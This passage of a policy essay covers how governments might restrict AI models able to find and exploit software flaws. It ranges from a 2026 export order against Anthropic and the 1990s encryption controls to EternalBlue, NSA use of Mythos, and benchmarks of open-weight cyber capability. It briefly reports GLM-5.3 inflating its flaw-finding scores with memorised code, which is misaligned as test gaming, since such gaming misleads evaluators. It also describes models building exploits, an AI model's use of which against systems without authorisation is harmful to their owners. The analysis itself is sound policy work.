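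Anthropic answered that the danger was not real. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable had found. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but more than 80 of her colleagues also thought the threat was overstated.

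Two features of the order are hard to explain even if the danger was real. It covered Mythos 5, but the vetted partners using that model already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to cut them off. It also let Americans keep using Fable, so if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept exploiting the bypass. Temporarily suspending only Fable, for everyone, would have addressed the stated problem better without cutting off the defenders who used Mythos 5.

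The duration is another weak point. An emergency can justify a few days of caution while engineers examine the evidence, but approved American organisations waited 14 days for a model even though the government had given no reason to distrust its users.

Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, citing concerns about domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

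An administration official told Axios that no other model posed the same risk because none had reached the level of Mythos. That claim is doubtful because the AI Security Institute had already seen GPT-5.5 complete the same simulated company attack as Mythos Preview. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unlawful (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The ruling makes the suspicion about the June order more plausible, but it concerned a different department and dispute.

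There is also evidence against a vendetta. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Within two weeks, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic as soon as the two sides had a deal. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. The public record does not establish a political motive, but because the government issued the order by private letter and published no criteria, neither Anthropic nor anyone else could rule one out.

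Amodei had himself argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against favouritism. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the department had tested all comparable models against the same standard. Publishing the answer would do more to resolve the accusation that the order was political than any statement about motives.

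### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996 American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the government limited exports because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export programs with 40-bit keys, but not programs with much longer keys. Netscape therefore offered Americans a version of its browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else a 40-bit version.

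Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find the key to a session encrypted with the export version, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. At that speed, finding a 128-bit key would have taken him hundreds of trillions of times the age of the universe.

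Foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong methods. A bank in Zurich could buy one of these instead of the weak American version, so the rule cost American firms sales without keeping the bank's messages readable. Software companies used this argument heavily in Congress.

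Publication weakened the controls further. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Even if the government had punished him, it could not have retrieved the program by then.

The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in the back, but refused to let him export a disk with the same code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this by printing the program's source code in books, shipping the books to Europe and scanning the pages to rebuild the program.

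Court challenges added pressure but did not settle whether the controls were lawful. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he would have needed a licence to publish his encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restricted it before publication. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the government rewrote the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but by then the government had lifted the main controls.

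The new rules of January 2000 let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after one technical review. People who published source code only had to notify the government. Sales to countries under US embargo remained illegal.

The controls gave the intelligence agencies several years in which many ordinary foreigners used browsers with weak encryption. But software makers kept the old export ciphers so that their products would still work with older systems. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using these ciphers, which exposed Americans along with everyone else.

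Encryption is an imperfect comparison for Mythos because it mainly protects its user, while a hacking model serves attackers and defenders alike, so the case for keeping the model from strangers is stronger. An encryption program can also be printed in a book, scanned and run on a home computer, whereas a frontier model is too large to distribute that way and needs expensive chips to run. Legion's complaint tried to extend the speech argument by describing Fable and its answers as informational material, but the case ended before a judge could rule on whether a commercial service with secret weights deserves the same protection as a student's published code.

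### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technology, which each member writes into its own export law. Its members include Russia but not China. In December 2013 the members added a category, "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

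Under the definition, the software must be built or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. An exploit for the hospital's scan program makes the server run the attacker's instructions, so it would qualify if it also got past the operating system's protections.

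The members controlled the systems used to create, operate and deliver intrusion software, such as the control panel of a spyware product, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a traveller with an infected laptop would then have been exporting it. The control on technology caused the trouble, because "technology" includes know-how. If a researcher in Boston found the hospital flaw and the program's maker was in Spain, the maker would need a detailed account of how to exploit the flaw. That account could also count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might have had to wait for a licence while the flaw stayed open.

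The American rules that the Commerce Department proposed in May 2015 went further than many researchers had feared. They would have required licences for every destination except Canada, and the department said it would normally refuse licences for products with zero-day exploits. The department received more than 260 comments within two months, most of them hostile. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences because its engineers, who are of many nationalities, discuss flaws with one another every day. Anthropic had the same difficulty in 2026, when an export rule applied inside its own offices.

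The department never put that proposal into force, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text. Moussouris, who later criticised the June order, joined the American delegation as a technical expert.

In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means sharing information about an attack with the people dealing with it. The members also narrowed the control on software to tools that command intrusion software, and exempted ordinary update systems. These changes allowed the Boston researcher to send the exploit to Spain without asking for permission.

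The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. It works mainly through an exemption called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send controlled tools to most countries without a licence. Exporters still generally need a licence for government customers, and for many private ones, in countries of concern such as China and Russia. The rule is more lenient towards banks and civilian hospitals in those countries. The exemption never covers an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on somebody's systems without permission.

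This rule depends on the destination, the customer and the purpose, while the June order depended only on nationality. An order modeled on the 2021 rule could have kept Mythos from Chinese military intelligence while letting a bank in Toronto keep using it. But it would have suited Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, because Mythos had few users and Anthropic already vetted them. A seller with millions of anonymous customers cannot easily find out what each one intends.

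The Wassenaar controls have had some effect on the companies they targeted. Italy withdrew a general export permit from the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers from the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. Those firms had offices, contracts and named customers that a prosecutor could investigate. Firms in countries outside the arrangement, especially Israel, kept selling spyware under their own governments' rules.

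### What an order can switch off

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. In three years, customs investigators did not come close to ending access to PGP. Anthropic ran Fable on computers it controlled, so it could cut off every user, and the company could be prosecuted in the United States. PGP was on thousands of private computers in many countries, and each owner could make more copies.

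An order could not switch off a model once its developer has published the weights, because copies can spread as PGP did. US export regulations also largely exempt published software, so publishing the weights weakens both legal and practical control.

Even for a hosted model, shutting off access has limited effect. It could not restrict Kimi K2.7, which an American export order does not govern, although Anthropic found that Kimi could identify the same flaws as Fable in Amazon's report. It also does not recover exploits that a customer has already written with the model, or answers that a rival has saved for distillation.

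## Intelligence agencies as holders

A government that doesn't trust companies to guard hacking models could keep the strongest ones for itself. In the United States the obvious holder is the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence and helps protect the military's networks. Its staff already know how to find and use zero-days, and it answers to courts and congressional committees. But the NSA has lost control of a powerful hacking tool before, and attacks that used it caused billions of dollars in damage.

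### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a memory error in the Windows file-sharing service. It let an attacker run code on another machine without a password. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the exploit had been stolen. The thieves, who called themselves the Shadow Brokers, had started leaking NSA tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). They published EternalBlue the following spring.

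| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without help from the user. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. Estimates of the damage range from several hundred million dollars to $4 billion. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services. The health department later put the cost at £92 million.

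NotPetya did more damage. Russian military intelligence slipped it into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there to shipping, drug and delivery companies around the world. The White House estimated the cost at $10 billion. EternalBlue didn't cause all of that damage, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach machines that were patched against EternalBlue.

The patch was almost two months old when WannaCry struck, so slow patching shares the blame with the NSA. But secrecy had made the patching problem worse. Microsoft supported Windows XP until 2014, so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it first used it, even hospitals running XP would have received a routine fix years before anyone stole the exploit. Reporting it then would also have meant giving up whatever intelligence the agency collected over those five years, and outsiders cannot judge what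 that was worth.

### Which flaws the government keeps

American agencies already had a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the competing interests of different parts of the government. The White House first published the rules in November 2017, amid concern about hoarded exploits and attacks made with lost American tools (Washington Times, 2017).

The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. An agency that finds a new flaw unknown to the public submits a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation. Other agencies have five working days to declare an interest. If they can't agree, a board decides. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury,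 State, Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. Every year, the board has to reconsider any flaw it has decided to keep.

The members consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against how useful the flaw is for spying, policing or military operations, and whether another method would work as well. They also consider relations with allies and American companies' business. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator and formerly head of the NSA's hacking unit, argued for keeping some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017)).

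Suppose the NSA finds the missing length check in the hospital scan program, and a clinic that treats a foreign country's missile engineers runs the same program. If the agency kept the flaw secret, it would learn something from the engineers' records, but every American hospital with the program would stay open to attack. The Department of Health and Human Services has no permanent seat on the board, but it could ask to take part. The NSA has a seat and also supplies the secretariat that runs the process, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes.

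Some flaws never reach the board. The process excludes badly configured systems, the misuse of ordinary features, and devices whose makers gave them no security at all. An agency can also keep a flaw out of the normal process because of a sensitive operation or an agreement with a foreign or private partner, and then it reports the flaw only to the board's chair. A contract with an AI model's developer could allow this if it includes confidentiality terms. The agencies do not appear to have said publicly whether flaws they find with a company's model go through the full process.

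### A monthly board and thousands of flaws

The first public count, released in 2025, showed that the agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many they kept. By November 2026, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software alone. The board normally meets once a month. If it met for eight hours each time and spent one hour on each flaw, it would decide 96 cases a year and take more than 60 years to get through all 6,009.

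Another option is to decide by category. For example, a rule might send every flaw in software that American hospitals use straight to the maintainer, and the board would debate only flaws in products that few people outside a rival's armed forces use. The NSA would lose some of its best ways into targets' systems, because the most useful targets often use Windows and the same routers as everyone else.

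Better models also weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret. RAND's study of zero-days, from before models of this kind existed, found that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7 percent of a typical stockpile within a year. An agency that kept 100 flaws could expect to lose about six in that time. Suppose instead that rivals with comparable models find 40 percent of the remaining flaws each year. They would have 40 of the 100 after one year and 64 after two, and they would probably not announce it. By keeping those flaws secret, the agency would leave its own country exposed to rivals who already knew about them.

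An intelligence agency loses less by disclosing a software flaw if a model can find a replacement within a week. However, an agency that expects the flaws it holds to stay usable for only weeks may use them at once and on many targets, which would make the period before disclosure more dangerous.

Companies now make some of the same choices. ChinaTalk describes Glasswing as an attempt at a private-sector version of the equities process. Anthropic decides who hears about a flaw first and how long the details stay secret. It has published deadlines for disclosure and says it looks for flaws to get them fixed, so it doesn't face the NSA's temptation to keep a flaw for use. But it has a long list of confirmed but unreported flaws, which a spy could want as much as the model. No board representing outside interests decides which flaws Anthropic should report first.

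### The spies had it before the civilian defenders

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, moved to cut Anthropic off and told its contractors to do the same. Two months later, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) adds that one source placed the NSA among the partners Anthropic had not named. The government was meanwhile arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. That argument is harder to believe if the government's largest spy agency had chosen to use one of them.

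The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian government bodies and essential services defend themselves. It had no access to Mythos Preview in April, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's capabilities. Axios notes that the administration had spent the past year reducing CISA's capacity. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reports that CISA got full access around 10 June, still without clear guidance from the White House. The NSA therefore had the model at least seven weeks before CISA, which advises water companies and hospitals. Public accounts don't establish whether Anthropic, the White House or CISA's own troubles caused the delay.

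When the June export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access too. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites a person who thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to test them, reportedly had permission to use Mythos only through Glasswing. They regained access after the government lifted the restrictions.

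An agency that uses a model on a company's computers holds the model only as long as the company and every other part of the government allow it to. A copy of the weights on the agency's own machines would be harder to take away. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean either arrangement, or just a chance to test a model on classified networks, and the NSA has not made clear which it has.

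A presidential directive, also from June, required the national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to avoid depending on one supplier. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shown the agency an unreleased model.

### The executive order and its voluntary tests

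The US government already tested some models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers and had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers supplied versions with weaker safeguards for these tests.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a central role in its voluntary scheme. Officials had 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House, CISA and others. Developers may let the government preview such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, whom the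 developer and the government may choose together.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Trump cancelled its signing in May because he feared it would slow American companies down. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), David Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying a release. He is probably right, but a month also gives defenders little time. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw reported by Anthropic, not counting the time to find it, check it or install the patch.

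Who gets the model first also matters, because for up to a month the government would have it and most defenders would not. Anthropic's models found about 91 suspected flaws a day in open-source code during 2026, so a search of the same size would find about 2,700 in 30 days. The order allows for conditions on how the government uses a model, but it does not specify them or forbid the NSA to look for flaws it can use. An agreement to report every flaw found in the test month to the software's maintainer would remove this worry, though the NSA would lose some flaws it could have used.

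Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers cannot refuse the NSA's label or see the test behind it, even though they can decline to hand over their models. There is a good reason to keep the test secret, because publishing it would tell attackers which models to steal and let developers train their models for it. But secrecy also prevents developers from challenging mistakes, and customers can't tell a harmless model from one that the NSA has chosen not to discuss. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had also been directed to stop publishing its test results. If those reports are correct, the public lost an independent source of evidence in the same month the secret tests began to take shape.

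In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says a president can't go further than a voluntary scheme without Congress, because existing security laws give no obvious basis for forcing a developer to submit a model. But the June export order showed that officials had other ways to apply pressure.

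In August the White House told the major developers that the tests would not cover open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that on the same day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called for the world to adopt American open models. Testing before release is most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights.

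A more practical part of the order, which attracted less attention, told the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government coordinate their searches, confirm flaws and decide which patches come first. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. A clearinghouse could spare maintainers many duplicate reports. But companies contribute voluntarily, and some may hesitate to send an unfixed flaw to a body that involves a spy agency. The order doesn't mention the equities process or bar the NSA from using what it learns through the clearinghouse.

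### Testing American networks and studying foreign ones

Nearly everything the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from unnamed officials. The best-supported use is defensive. Current and former officials told the New York Times in August that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, which fits the account of the red teams.

The most dramatic claim about this work was probably a misunderstanding. In June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. After The Economist repeated this, its defence editor wrote that an American official had told him that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. Such an exercise can still find serious weaknesses,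 but testers often start with access that a foreign spy would first have to obtain. Nick Polk, a White House cybersecurity official, made a similar point in May, saying that attackers have to get into a network before they can exploit the flaws inside it (MeriTalk).

Evidence of offensive use is much weaker. The same officials told the New York Times that the NSA was evaluating how well Mythos could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A spy agency has little reason to look for such weaknesses unless it might exploit them, but testing whether a model can find them falls well short of breaking in. No public evidence shows that the United States has entered a foreign network with Mythos, but such an operation would be secret, so the lack of evidence is only weak evidence that none has taken place.

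Michael Sulmeyer, the former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk that such a model would give leaders more options on a larger scale, and that it could give Ukraine an advantage if Russia had nothing comparable. Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, said in the same conversation that he did not know what the company had arranged with the government. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, told the May audience that Mythos would "fundamentally" change warfare. He also suggested that private companies might take over parts of the military's cyber mission, while warfighters kept the tasks that only a government may perform. That would make the choice between companies and governments as holders less clear, because a contractor could run the model while the Pentagon chose the targets.

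Defensive and offensive technical work are hard to separate. A flaw that a red team finds in an American base's router also exists in the same model of router in Tehran. Both routers become safer if the NSA reports the flaw and stay vulnerable if it keeps the flaw secret. The agency's purpose is therefore easier to judge from what it does with a flaw than from its search for one, but the public never sees that decision.

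### The encryption warning of December

On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the findings did not present an immediate and widespread threat, but they still urged industry to upgrade quickly.

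The agencies did not identify the discoveries. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced research on lattice cryptography, which protects secrets with a mathematical puzzle about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The main new standards for post-quantum cryptography, the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, rely on lattices. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shown its results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing. The company said the findings had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the attack would need a quantum computer more powerful than any that now exists.

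It is unclear whether the agencies meant this research, because the NSA referred to several companies. In separate guidance, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up the move to post-quantum methods and left the lattice standards unchanged. This guidance is consistent with the new attack, which only raises doubts about lattices, whereas a large quantum computer would certainly break RSA, an older method that protects much of the web. Some people took the warning to mean that AI had already broken encryption. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence of this but agreed that businesses should upgrade soon.

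A weakness in an encryption method takes much longer to repair than a missing length check because thousands of products have to change. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish their changes. The NSA warns that adversaries are now collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. American intelligence also collects foreign messages, so a secret method of breaking encryption would be worth more to the NSA than almost any flaw in a program.

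In this case, companies made the discoveries and told the government, and Anthropic published its results. Other governments' cryptographers can check them, and the NSA could not have kept them to itself. If the NSA had been the only holder of such a model, it would have had to choose between warning everyone and reading other countries' messages, and nobody outside the agency would have known about the choice.

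### Oversight, theft and surveillance

Public accountability is the best reason to prefer a government to a company. Congress can question the NSA's director under oath and cut his budget, and a president who loses an election loses control of the agency. Few of these checks apply to Anthropic. But the checks on the NSA work poorly when almost everything it does is secret. Warner sits on the committee that oversees the NSA, and he apparently misunderstood what the agency had done. Without revealing any method, the government could publish figures such as how many flaws it found with AI each year, how many it kept secret and for how long.

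The NSA has real expertise, and it can test models against classified networks that no company may see. Its own attack capability might also deter some foreign attacks. But none of these advantages requires it to be the only holder. The agency knows a great deal about military systems and foreign spies, and much less about how a small water company runs its pumps. CISA, which is closer to that problem, had fewer resources and got the model later than the NSA did.

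Theft of a hacking model could do more damage than the theft of EternalBlue did in 2017. EternalBlue depended on one flaw and lost value as people patched their machines, but a stolen model could find new flaws to replace it. Model weights are harder to smuggle out than an exploit because the files are very large, though exploits that an agency writes with the model would be as easy to steal as EternalBlue was. Agencies also rely on contractors, as AI companies do. Edward Snowden was working for one when he copied a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013, and a contractor's employee helped the Discord group gain access to Mythos Preview.

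A government can also turn the capability on its own citizens, a danger that Anthropic's customers do not pose in the same way. The Pentagon's dispute with the company was partly about this. The Pentagon wanted a standard of "all lawful purposes", which offers less protection than it seems to, because agencies first interpret the law in secret and courts may not review the interpretation until years later. A secret court first approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

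Kosiba said in August that people would always check whether the NSA's use of AI complied with surveillance law. Nobody has publicly documented the NSA using Mythos against Americans. But a shortage of skilled staff used to limit how many phones and computers an agency could break into, whatever the law allowed. A model that works around the clock removes much of that limit. Human review at the end is also a weak safeguard if one analyst has to approve thousands of results a day.

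A company's contract can restrain an agency in a way the agency's own rules cannot, as long as the agency uses the model on the company's computers. Anthropic could refuse a use and, if it kept logs, notice a violation. It could do neither if it handed over the weights. Hosted access is therefore safer for Americans' privacy, though the NSA would have to accept that a company, or another government department, could switch the model off again.

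## Open-weight models and how long restriction lasts

A developer can cut off any user of a model that runs on its own computers, but this doesn't stop anyone who can download a comparable model. In late August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.3, less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Mythos Preview in one test of exploit writing, but it seems to be well behind the best American models in tests of long attacks. Estimates of the lead range from about four months to about seven, partly because they measure different skills.

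### Four months or seven

Researchers usually estimate how far open models lag by finding the first closed model (one whose weights are private) that scored about the same as a given open model on a test, then counting the months between the two releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with older frontier models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had shrunk.

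The American government's testing centre, CAISI, puts the results of several benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. A model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves half of a set of similar tasks, the stronger one solves about 91 percent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model level with Opus 4.6. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

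Epoch AI found a longer lag for the same model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared scores on Epoch's index of cyber capability in October.

| Tester | Open model | What the estimate rests on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Just under 7 |
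| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks on one scale | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's September assessment | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 |

The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are only two or three months apart, but they fall on either side of the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. CAISI's estimate of four months puts it level with models from mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That would mean anyone can already download a model of roughly the Mythos generation. Epoch's estimate of six or seven months puts it level with models from January or February, which would mean the free models have not yet made that jump.

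Past lags are also a poor guide to how long the next capability will stay restricted. Suppose closed models improve slowly until February and then jump in April. An open model that reaches the February level in June has a lag of four months. If no open model reaches the April level until December, that capability has stayed restricted for eight months, twice the last published estimate. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the April jump.

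Even so, official forecasts now look too long. In June, Anthropic expected many developers to reach this class within 6 to 12 months, and ENISA expected open-weight models to take 9 to 12 months. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think free Chinese models are dangerous, so the tests behind this claim deserve a close look.

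### Almost level at writing exploits

In July the two government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before its weights were due for release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, the set of 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's script engine, which gives a model credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running its own code. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 did not gain full control through any of the 41 flaws, while the American models, which the institutes tested with their outer safeguards switched off, did so through 20 on average.

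Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark were very different. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14 percent). With this many attempts, two equally good models could easily differ by four percentage points by chance, so the test found no reliable difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

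The July and September results conflict less than they seem. The institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best models of July, whereas Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, its own model from April. A Chinese model can match Mythos Preview and still be well behind its successors. Mythos Preview's 14 percent also looks low for a model that had earlier gained full control through 21 of the 41 flaws. The two figures could both be right if it can exploit about half the flaws but succeeds in only two or three out of ten attempts on each of those.

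Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 was a large step up from GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program's execution 4 percent of the time, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

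Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model, as a skilled attacker would. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's script engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a victim's computer when they opened a malicious page. In another, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Anthropic chose to publish these individual successes, and an expert was present for all of them, so they don't show what a beginner could do.

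### Results on longer attacks and websites

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The Straits Times notes that the two sets of tests were not identical, so the scores of 23 and 90 percent are only roughly comparable.

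Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. If a model remembers the original file, it can find a planted flaw by spotting the line that changed. A real attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean original to compare with. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorised code inflates the scores of both open and closed models, by an unknown amount in each case.

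In November the Israeli company A Security published a test in which Chinese models matched or beat the closed ones. The company generated new web applications, which no model could have seen in training, and gave each one 14 planted flaws and realistic defences. Each model powered the company's own system of four AI agents, which worked through the same 100 leads in three runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86 percent per run, a difference of one flaw in an application with 14. The other closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did worse.

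The models differed more clearly in price. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures exclude the cost of finding the leads, so a complete search would cost more. DeepSeek's low price may help explain why the FBI found its Flash models so often on attackers' ARTEX systems.

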